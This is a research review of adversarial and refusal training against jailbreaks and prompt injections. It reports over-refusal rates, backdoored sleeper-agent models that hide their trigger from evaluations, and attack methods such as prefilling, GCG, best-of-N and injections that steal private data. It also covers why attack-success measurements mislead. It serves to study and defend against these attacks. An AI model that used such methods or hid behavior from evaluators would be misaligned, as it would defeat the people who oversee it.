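Why doesn't a model that represents harm stop partway through a harmful answer? Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trace this to where safety training has its effect. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models behind them. At each position $k$ in a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$, they computed

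$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chat model and the base model is 0 when both assign the same probabilities to the next token, and it grows as their predictions differ. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

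A model can look safe with little more than a refusal phrase at the start of its answers. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but when Qi and colleagues started its answers with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product of two factors:

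$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 and changes nothing else, the answer becomes 500 times less likely. An attacker who can supply that token, or find a suffix that makes it likely, gets past the whole defense.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with refusals almost never produces the start of a harmful answer, so there is little chance to penalize what comes next.

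Qi and colleagues therefore made such examples. They took 256 harmful requests with harmful answers, cut each answer off at a random point within the first 100 tokens, and trained Llama 2 7B chat to refuse from there. Half of the time, they trained it to refuse from the start as usual. They also mixed in ordinary instructions. The table gives the ASR in percent. HEx-PHI, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are collections of harmful requests.

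| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The attack in the prefilling rows is close to the one used in training. GCG and varied sampling were held out, and the protection clearly extended to them, with little harm to ordinary answers. But both work largely by getting the model past its usual refusal phrase, the weakness that the training addressed. A rephrasing attack may give the model no reason to refuse at any point in the answer. DERTA also trains refusal throughout the answer, and Li and colleagues' red teamers usually jailbroke the model trained with it.

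A more recent alternative to prefilled examples of this kind also gets a deeper effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains on preferences between answers in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses each token between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe answers, averaged over three models, was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with staged training. The staged models also resisted prefilling better.

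### What latent training and rerouting change

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions, which would make it harder to remove. They compared the original Llama 2 7B chat model with versions trained on perturbations of the embeddings or the fourth layer. They took the activation differences within 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that accounted for most of the variation. They also removed each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

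| Model | Variation along first direction | Variation along second direction | Requests still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

LAT concentrated refusal in two directions, the opposite of what Abbas and colleagues expected. Removing the LAT model's refusal direction was also more effective than removing the other models' directions, in all three models. They conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to the removal of its own direction than ordinary safety training did, but the evidence is weak because the two results, 16.9% and 20.4%, have overlapping confidence intervals. The advantage of embedding perturbations is much clearer.

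This result is evidence against the idea that LAT protects a model by giving it many independent ways to refuse, at least in Llama 2 7B, the only model studied. It doesn't show that LAT generalizes badly to text attacks. A more concentrated refusal signal could even help if more kinds of harmful prompt activate it.

Rerouting changes harmful states directly, but Simko and colleagues point out that nothing in its loss makes the new harmful states similar to each other. In a model with 4,096 numbers per state, a new state at a right angle to the old direction can still lie anywhere in the remaining 4,095 dimensions. Two harmful prompts that start with similar states can therefore end up with very different ones.

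The circuit-breaker loss does not require a model's harmful states to cluster. This fits the gibberish that circuit breakers tend to produce under attack, and it suggests that rerouting disrupts harmful answers without creating a general refusal state that a new attack would also trigger. But this argument is mostly about the loss, and a trained network could cluster its harmful states anyway.

### A planted behavior that survived adversarial training

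When attack success falls during training, the model may have lost the harmful behavior or may only have learned to show it under narrower conditions. *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) is relevant because the researchers planted the behavior and knew what triggered it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behavior persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, so they looked safe in evaluations but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

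If no training prompt contains the trigger, a model that has lost the behavior can have exactly the same training loss as one that shows it only when triggered. The two models can still respond very differently to triggered prompts. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 2 7B chat by fine-tuning it on 100 refusals and on 100 harmful answers to prompts with a trigger. The model then complied with 7.6% of harmful requests without the trigger and 90.9% with it.

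A low attack success rate on the training attacks can't show whether the model has become safer in general or has learned to recognize those attacks. R2D2 may have learned to recognize them, since it was less likely to comply with requests that had a GCG suffix than with plain requests.

Hubinger and colleagues' results don't show that adversarial training usually hides vulnerability to jailbreaks, or that such vulnerabilities are as persistent as a planted behavior. Their models had learned to misbehave on a particular cue, so adversarial training could sharpen a distinction the models already made. Developers don't train chat models to comply with jailbreaks, and many different prompts can work. Sheshadri and colleagues' backdoor experiments with LAT also showed that a planted behavior doesn't always survive.

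## Evidence from deployed systems

Most of the models in these experiments are small and open, so researchers can retrain and attack them freely. Large commercial models are harder to study because their developers train them on private data and add filters. Public evidence on these models comes from a few research papers, system cards (the safety reports developers publish with new models), and government institutes that test models and their safeguards.

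### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

When a chat service turns down a request, either the model has refused or a separate filter has blocked the exchange. Only the first is a result of refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both layers for the company's flagship model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse, partly through adversarial training against jailbreaks. A fast classifier identifies conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model checks those conversations and blocks high-risk answers. In higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes. For biology, OpenAI trains the model and the filters separately, so that a jailbreak that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developers are adopting this kind of layering, known as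 defense in depth, more widely.

Developers use the attacks they find to improve both layers. In an update on its work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, OpenAI said that AISI's findings led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. AISI had also found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests without a redesign for each one. OpenAI used a set of these to both improve and evaluate its monitors. A good score on those jailbreaks shows that OpenAI has fixed the known vulnerabilities, but it is weak evidence that the monitors would catch new attacks.

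OpenAI doesn't publish the full set of attacks it trains on, so an outsider who tries a jailbreak on Astra can't tell whether that jailbreak was held out of training. OpenAI can tell, which makes its own tests valuable, but it chooses which tests to run and publish.

### Old attacks and fresh ones on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's unusually detailed account of training a deployed model on found attacks. It covers indirect prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. These injections hide instructions in material the model reads for a user.

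Google DeepMind continuously runs several automated attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. In its main tests, the attacker tries to make the model leak private information, such as a passport number, from the user's conversation. The attacker can plant one piece of text but doesn't know the number, and succeeds only if the model sends the number out through a specific function call. One of the attacks, TAP, rewrites the planted text in natural language. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes the text and another criticizes it, guided by the target's output probabilities. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps the ones that make success more likely, much as GCG does. A highly successful attack against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to create.

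To prepare Gemini 2.5, the researchers turned these attacks into training data in three steps:

1. They wrote varied conversations that used many different tools and kinds of private information.
2. They ran the three attacks and had a language model expand the successful ones into thousands of variants.
3. They added a warning about private information to the prompt and kept the answers that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked.

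They fine-tuned on the resulting pairs and also applied reinforcement learning. The training data included an email tool but left out a calendar tool.

The first test replayed 1,799 prompts that the researchers had optimized against Gemini 2.0, with five tools that were absent from the fine-tuning. The prompts' attack success rate (ASR) was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then reran the three attacks directly against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the best ASR in percent for stealing a passport number.

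| Attack | Tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email (in training) | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| TAP | Calendar (left out) | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | Email | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Actor-Critic | Calendar | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6 | 0 |

Shi and colleagues say that without the second test they would have overestimated how robust Gemini 2.5 was. They report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points over these six rows. That average includes falls of 98.6 and 5.4 points, and a real attacker would use TAP.

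Output from all three attacks had seeded the training data, so none of them was new to the model. Training on TAP's earlier results did not stop it from finding new ones or make it search for longer. Its best result took 2,160 queries with each tool on Gemini 2.5, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 on Gemini 2.0.

The two natural-language attacks did better with the calendar tool, which was left out of the training data, than with the email tool. This suggests that some of the protection was specific to tools in the training data. But both attacks had also done better with the calendar on Gemini 2.0, so the tool probably explains part of the difference. The 0% for Beam Search may also overstate the model's robustness. Against some of the other defenses that Shi and colleagues tested, attacks optimized against the undefended model beat attacks optimized against the defended one. They suspect that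 the defended model gave the search a poor signal while remaining vulnerable, as happened with obfuscated gradients in image classifiers.

Gemini 2.5 also differs from Gemini 2.0 in many ways besides this training. Shi and colleagues think its greater ability probably helped the natural-language attacks, because a model that is good at following instructions can also be good at following an attacker's. The fine-tuning may therefore have improved robustness more than the table suggests.

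In the one setting where the two were compared, a simple warning helped more than the training. The warning, placed after the untrusted text, cut the TAP attack's success rate on the calendar tool to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But it tells the model not to share private data, and a user may want the model to share that data with someone they trust.

The gap between old and fresh injection attacks is more likely to carry over to jailbreaks than the percentages are. In both cases, the developer trains on attacks already found, while the attacker can search for new ones. But the model has to learn something different for each, because an injected instruction may not look harmful at all. Injection is also harder for the attacker, because only one exact function call counts as success, while many different answers to a jailbreak prompt can count as harmful.

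### OpenAI's trained attackers

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI defends Atlas, a browser whose agent can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to keep finding new prompt injections. Before committing to an injection, this attacker can test it in a simulator, read the simulated agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the text. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently work.

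In December 2025, OpenAI retrained the Atlas agent in response to a new class of attack found by its automated attacker, and released the new version to all users. The attacker had also found strategies that were missing from OpenAI's human red teaming and from outside reports. This is good evidence that the method finds new attacks, but OpenAI's post gives no success rates from before or after the retraining, so it doesn't show how far the protection extended.

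OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports results for a later attacker, trained through self-play against a varied group of defending models. The attacker and defenders are separate models, unlike in Self-RedTeam. In a set of new scenarios, GPT-Red found successful injections against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks to train GPT-5.6. The most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

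The improvement looks smaller on attacks from other sources. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results on a benchmark of indirect injections. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained with GPT-Red. GPT-5.5 isn't a clean control, though, because OpenAI had been training its models with weaker versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.3. On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, so much lower rates are possible, but the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from adversarial training.

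Astra continued this training and made more progress on outside attacks. Its failure rate on GPT-Red's indirect injections was 0.21%, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an 18-fold reduction. On 1,810 attacks from competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance per attempt would be

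$$1-(1-0.27)^{1/15} \approx 2.1\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-0.085)^{1/15} \approx 0.6\%$$

which is a reduction of about three and a half times. Part of even that may come from filters, because Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. (The 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol also differs from the 20.0% that Anthropic reported, so scores from the two companies' cards aren't comparable.)

Training on GPT-Red's attacks will also tend not to protect against the kinds of attack GPT-Red is bad at. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that develop over a conversation and has limited ability to use injections hidden in images.

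### Jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra

The Astra card also gives jailbreak results for the model without production filters, which are more direct evidence about refusal training. For the first test, OpenAI had attacker models, including GPT-Red, write jailbreaks against its earlier models. Half of the prompts came from a held-out attacker, which OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The next table converts the card's refusal rates to ASR in percent.

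| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Highest possible Astra ASR for the held-out attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 88.5 | 94.2 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Biology, severe | 87.9 | 89.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Violence, moderate | 77.7 | 78.4 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| Violence, severe | 62.0 | 51.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 43.0 | 41.0 | 8.5 | 17.0 |

OpenAI doesn't separate the results by attacker, but the overall ASR limits how high the held-out attacker's ASR could be. If half of the prompts came from the held-out attacker, its ASR would be at most twice the overall figure, and only if all the successful attacks were its own. Under that assumption, Astra refused at least 83% of the held-out attacker's cybersecurity jailbreaks and at least 89% of its others.

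This is strong evidence that the protection extends beyond the attackers used in training, at least for fixed prompts. But the prompts were chosen to break earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly, and some of the prompts may exploit quirks that Astra never had. Gemini 2.5 also did well on attacks made for its predecessor, but TAP then succeeded against it 94.6% of the time. The strength of the evidence also depends on how much the held-out attacker differed from the others, and OpenAI says little about that for this test.

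The second test is closer to what a determined attacker would do. Automated attackers prompt the model over several turns and adapt to its answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. OpenAI says these attackers were held out and quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI calls this promising evidence of generalization, which seems fair, though OpenAI also built these attackers.

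OpenAI also attacked Astra with its filters switched on. Earlier cybersecurity jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, and neither did systematic variations of known attacks. Searches for new methods found more jailbreaks that obtained help with exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. One part of this effort used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack. The attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and the filters' internal policies, so an outsider would probably find the same search harder.

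Astra's robustness doesn't seem to come from refusing everything. OpenAI reports fewer unnecessary refusals overall than for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the rate on harmless biology questions rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. In an outside test by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of harmful biology requests and 4.7% of harmless ones, compared with 66.2% and 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

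### How much filters add

A good filter can make a poorly trained model look robust. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it concentrated on the system around the model for GPT-5.6 and invested further in the model for Astra. This fits the cybersecurity row of the table, where GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 41% of the jailbreaks when tested without the filters that users of the full product would have faced.

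According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports prompt injection success rates with and without safeguards when the model operates a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%, only about a quarter lower. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards, so the setting affected the success rate far more than the safeguards did.

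Anthropic's best-known jailbreak filters are classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested them over thousands of hours of red teaming aimed at universal jailbreaks. Under its grading instructions, an answer counts as a real breach only if it covers a minimum number of topics on a list written for that question, which is a stricter standard than the HarmBench judge's.

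*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, which combines probes on the chat model's activations with classifiers that judge a request and its answer together. It works in two stages, with a first check that uses little compute and flags what needs a closer look. HackerOne supported the human red teaming, and AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organization FAR.AI attacked various versions. Bailey and colleagues' attacks on activation probes worked much less well with text, which is all that a user at a chat window can send.

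Filters have practical advantages over refusal training. A developer can update one without retraining the chat model, as Peng and colleagues did in *Rapid Response*. A filter that reads the answer may also catch harmful content even if it doesn't recognize the trick in the prompt. But a filter trained on found jailbreaks may still generalize poorly to new ones.

### How long experts take to find a universal jailbreak

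AISI's red teamers usually attack a model together with its safeguards, so their results reflect the protection users encounter. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but in some areas jailbreaks are taking longer to find. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models.

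This progress is uneven. The UK government notes that protection still varies across companies, and it also varies by type of request within a single model. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the improvement to companies' effort and investment, not to more capable models.

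If training against biological jailbreaks taught a model to recognize jailbreaks in general, the other categories should have become harder to jailbreak too. The thirtyfold difference in AISI's times suggests that the training generalized little. But the model may also have had a filter that covered only biology, which would produce the same difference however well the refusal training generalized, and the times can't separate the two effects.

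Cybersecurity safeguards continued to fail in 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

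Astra did better in the outside tests that OpenAI describes. Four private red-teaming companies were told which safeguard had blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it unlock forbidden help without making the model much worse at the task. The criteria are sensible, but they differ from AISI's, and OpenAI chose both the criteria and the testers. The result therefore can't show whether AISI's red teamers would need longer to break Astra than they needed for GPT-5.6.

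## How much a measured success rate can show

Almost all the evidence on refusal training, from R2D2 to GPT-6 Astra, consists of attack success rates (ASRs). *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging can prevent fair comparison of attacks and defenses. Some of these errors are easy to calculate, and several are large enough to change which attack or defense looks best.

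### Small samples

Many of the experiments on adversarial training used 40 requests. Suppose that an attack fails on all 40. If its true success rate on requests of this kind is $p$, the chance of 40 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{40}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%$$

A 0% in one of these tables is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about 7%. With 100 requests, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 3.0%, and lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 requests with no successes.

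Rates in the middle of the range are less certain. MixAT's combined attack success rate of 15% on Zephyr means 6 successes in 40, and the standard 95% interval is about 7% to 29%. CAT's rate is 67.5%, with an interval of 52% to 80%, so MixAT's advantage over CAT is clear. The DualAT variant's rate is 22.5%, and its interval of 12% to 38% overlaps heavily with MixAT's. *MIXAT* reports that randomness affects models with intermediate success rates more than very robust or very weak ones.

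These intervals assume that the researchers chose their requests at random. *MIXAT* instead used the first 40 HarmBench test requests that don't involve copyright, though the trends were mostly stable when it tested some models on the whole set. Even a random sample would only support conclusions about similar requests under the same attack. Nobody can sample from attacks that don't exist yet, so zero successes in 40 with GCG puts no limit on the success rate of a later attack.

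### Repeated tries

An attacker can resend a request that fails, so a success rate measured with one try per request can understate the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the measured rate would be about 1%, but the chance of at least one success passes 50% after 69 tries and reaches $1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ after 100.

A developer who tries one request 100 times without getting a harmful answer has an upper bound of 3% on the success rate per try. If the rate were 3%, an attacker who made another 100 tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To get much assurance, the developer needs to make far more tries than the attacker will.

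The 63% also holds only if every request is equally hard. If half the requests have a 2% chance per try and the other half never work, the average single-try ASR is still 1%, but the ASR after 100 tries is 43%. If one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the ASR after 100 tries is still 1%. A developer therefore can't infer from a single-try ASR what a persistent attacker would achieve.

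Researchers have to measure how the attack success rate (ASR) rises with the number of attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each of 159 HarmBench requests and read every answer that their judge flagged. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASR was 0.6% for a single unaltered request, 41% with 100 altered copies and 78% with 10,000. With 10,000 copies, the ASR was 52% against a model with circuit breakers and 94% against an undefended Llama model. These are 2024 models, so the percentages are out of date, but the shape of the curve is still informative.

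If all the requests had been equally hard for Claude, 41% after 100 tries would have meant over 99% after 1,000. The real curve rose much more slowly because some requests were far harder than others. Hughes and colleagues fitted it with

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

where $N$ is the number of tries. Claude's two figures give a $b$ of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves $-\log(\text{ASR})$. The formula puts the ASR at about 62% for 1,000 tries. When they used results from 1,000 tries to forecast text attacks with 10,000, the average error was 4.4 points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, so forecasts well beyond the measured range are risky.

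The number of tries means little unless the tries differ. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt a thousand times provides no more information than sending it once. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting the median number of distinct responses per request, divided by the number of tries.

Repeating a harmful request can raise the attack success rate (ASR) even without a jailbreak. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 plain harmful requests to six models. The average ASR was 22.7% with 5 tries, 30.0% with 15, 34.3% with 36 and 36.8% with 80. Nearly half the increase came from Vicuna, a weakly defended model that went from 58% to 98%, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 5% to 9%. With 5 tries, a well-known role-play jailbreak called AIM averaged 23.3%, barely above the 22.7% for plain requests. Reporting the AIM result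 without that baseline would make the jailbreak look much more useful than it was.

An average attack success rate (ASR) can also hide risk in adversarially trained models. *MIXAT* sampled its Llama 3 model 10 times per prompt under the GCG attack and varied the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The average ASR hardly changed, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 10 rose with temperature.

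### Testing with the attack used in training

R2D2 was trained against GCG attacks. Its attack success rate was 5.5% under GCG and 60.8% under TAP. The GCG figure is a fair estimate of how often GCG works on new requests, but it is far too low as an estimate of how vulnerable the model is to attacks in general.

Let $R_A$ be the success rate of attack $A$, and let $R^*$ be the share of requests for which at least one allowed prompt works. Because $A$ can miss prompts that work, $R_A \le R^*$ for every model. Training against $A$ lowers $R_A$ directly but lowers $R^*$ only as far as the protection carries over to other prompts. As an invented example, suppose training lowers $R_A$ from 70% to 5% and $R^*$ from 100% to 80%. $R_A$ then underestimates the model's vulnerability by 75 points, up from 30. R2D2's results have the same pattern.

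Choosing between versions of a defense adds a separate error, even if none of them trained on the test attack. If ten versions all have a true ASR of 20% and the developer tests each on 40 requests, the best result will average about 11%, and publishing only that result makes the defense look stronger than it is. Hu and colleagues reduced this problem by tuning their settings on the CAT baseline and reusing them for DAT, but they still used quicker proxy tests to choose which models to evaluate fully.

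An independent attack, which nobody consulted while building the defense, removes the selection error and the advantage of familiarity. It still gives only a lower bound on $R^*$, and a weak independent attack can fail even against a weak model. The attack also has to differ in kind from those used in training, so PAIR is not a suitable test for a model trained on PAP. Beyer and colleagues warn that a defense looks better than it is when the target answers used by an attack have leaked into the defense's training data. The same judge can also be used in both training and testing, as in DAT, where StrongREJECT helped select the training prompts and then scored the tests.

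Independence is also lost once a developer tunes the defense against the attack, as happened with standard attacks on image classifiers.

### Errors by the judge

Even a judge that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless answers can greatly inflate the attack success rate (ASR) when a test collects many answers per request. If the test collects 100 answers and counts the request as a success when any of them is flagged, a model that never says anything harmful would have an ASR of 63%, assuming the judge's errors are independent. The calculation is the same as for repeated tries, with the judge's mistakes in place of the model's.

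The oldest method of judging counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. StrongREJECT asks for more. According to Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, it scores an answer as

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. An answer with $s=4$ and $c=3$ gets 0.625. A vague, unconvincing one with $s=2$ and $c=1$ gets 0.125, although it isn't a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes.

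One study used both a phrase search and the StrongREJECT instructions to score eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had a 96.0% success rate by the phrase search, the highest of the eight attacks, but 2.7% by the StrongREJECT instructions, the lowest. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English. In a separate test, the study asked Llama 2 7B each of 50 plain requests 100 times. The attack success rate was 100% by the phrase search and 50% by the StrongREJECT instructions. The 50% is uncertain too, because the study used a different model from the original StrongREJECT judge and did not check its accuracy against human labels.

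More modern judges also give different results. Beyer and colleagues found that two common ones differed by up to 25% depending on the attack and up to 24% depending on the model. Differences that large could account for many of the published improvements from one defense to the next.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels. People labeled 6,642 answers that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and by the paper's counts, they found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its description of the scores supports this reading.) On a balanced subset, four other judges, including HarmBench's, did only slightly better than chance.

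This is compatible with the HarmBench judge's 93% agreement with people in its original tests, because the new sample left out every answer that StrongREJECT rated safe, including nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The result shows that judges do poorly on difficult cases, and attacks that produce many answers produce many such cases. On the small model Gemma 3 1B, random variation had the highest ASR of the attacks compared, but the lowest after each ASR was multiplied by the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful.

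That correction applies to tests that keep one flagged answer per request. When a test keeps several, it is more likely that at least one is harmful. If a fifth of flagged answers are harmful and errors are independent, a request with ten flagged answers has an 89% chance of at least one harmful answer. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers instead of stopping at the first. Hughes and colleagues avoided most of this problem by reading the flagged answers themselves, though they counted any relevant information as a success, even if incomplete.

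False positives raise an attack's measured success rate, and missed harmful answers lower it, which makes a defense look stronger than it is. The human labeling in *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't show how often StrongREJECT misses harmful answers, because it didn't cover the answers that StrongREJECT judged safe. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that changing only the style of the answers raised the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 0.24. Adversarial training can change a model's style, and circuit breakers often make a model switch to gibberish, so a judge tested on the original model may be less accurate on the defended one. The human labeling did not include models with either defense.

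### Whether the answers are useful

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give an answer that is of little use. The complexity of some jailbreaks, such as those that put the whole conversation into a cipher, can cause the model to make more mistakes. If this always happened, a high attack success rate (ASR) would be less worrying than it looks.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much accuracy Anthropic's models lose when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers, to five multiple-choice science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under one automated attack designed to get past Anthropic's filters.

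The loss depended on the task. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a longer task, some of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. Models can earn some marks on multiple-choice questions by guessing, so the percentages probably understate how much ability they lost. Still, developers of the strongest models can't assume that jailbroken answers will be useless. Zhu and colleagues advise them not to rely on the loss of ability in safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a model is safe to release.

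Nobody has published the same measurement for R2D2, MixAT or DAT. Attack success rate would understate the value of a defense that lets some jailbreaks through but makes the resulting answers much worse.

### Refusing everything

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of 0%, so a low ASR means little without a measure of over-refusal. The table gives the percentage of XSTest's 250 harmless questions that each model in *MIXAT* answered.

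| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 98.8 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 33.6 | – | – | – |
| CAT | 50.0 | 48.4 | 52.4 | 42.0 |
| LAT | 93.2 | 84.4 | 78.8 | – |
| PAP-AT | 94.0 | 84.4 | 71.6 | 92.0 |
| DualAT | 47.2 | 32.8 | – | – |
| MixAT | 74.0 | 40.0 | 40.4 | 47.2 |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 56.4 | 47.6 | 46.8 | – |

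R2D2 answered a third of the harmless questions, yet for 77.5% of harmful requests, at least one attack in the suite got a harmful answer. On Zephyr, MixAT answered far more of the harmless questions and gave harmful answers to far fewer of the harmful requests. But on the other three models it refused more than half of the harmless questions, which makes its low attack success rates there less impressive.

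Some of MixAT's robustness clearly doesn't come from refusing more. Llama 3 answered 48.4% of the XSTest questions after CAT and 47.6% after MixAT with GCG suffixes, but the combined attack success rate was 82.5% for CAT and 15% for MixAT. Comparing defenses at similar levels of over-refusal is much more informative than comparing attack success rates alone.

Over-refusal also varies within one method. On Llama 3, the retrained LAT model in the table answered 84.4% of the XSTest questions, while Sheshadri and colleagues' published model answered 63.6% but had a much lower combined ASR. On Zephyr, stronger LAT settings cut the share answered from 93.2% to 38.4%. With RPO's protective instruction, Llama 3 answered 97.6% of the questions, but the combined ASR was still 100%.

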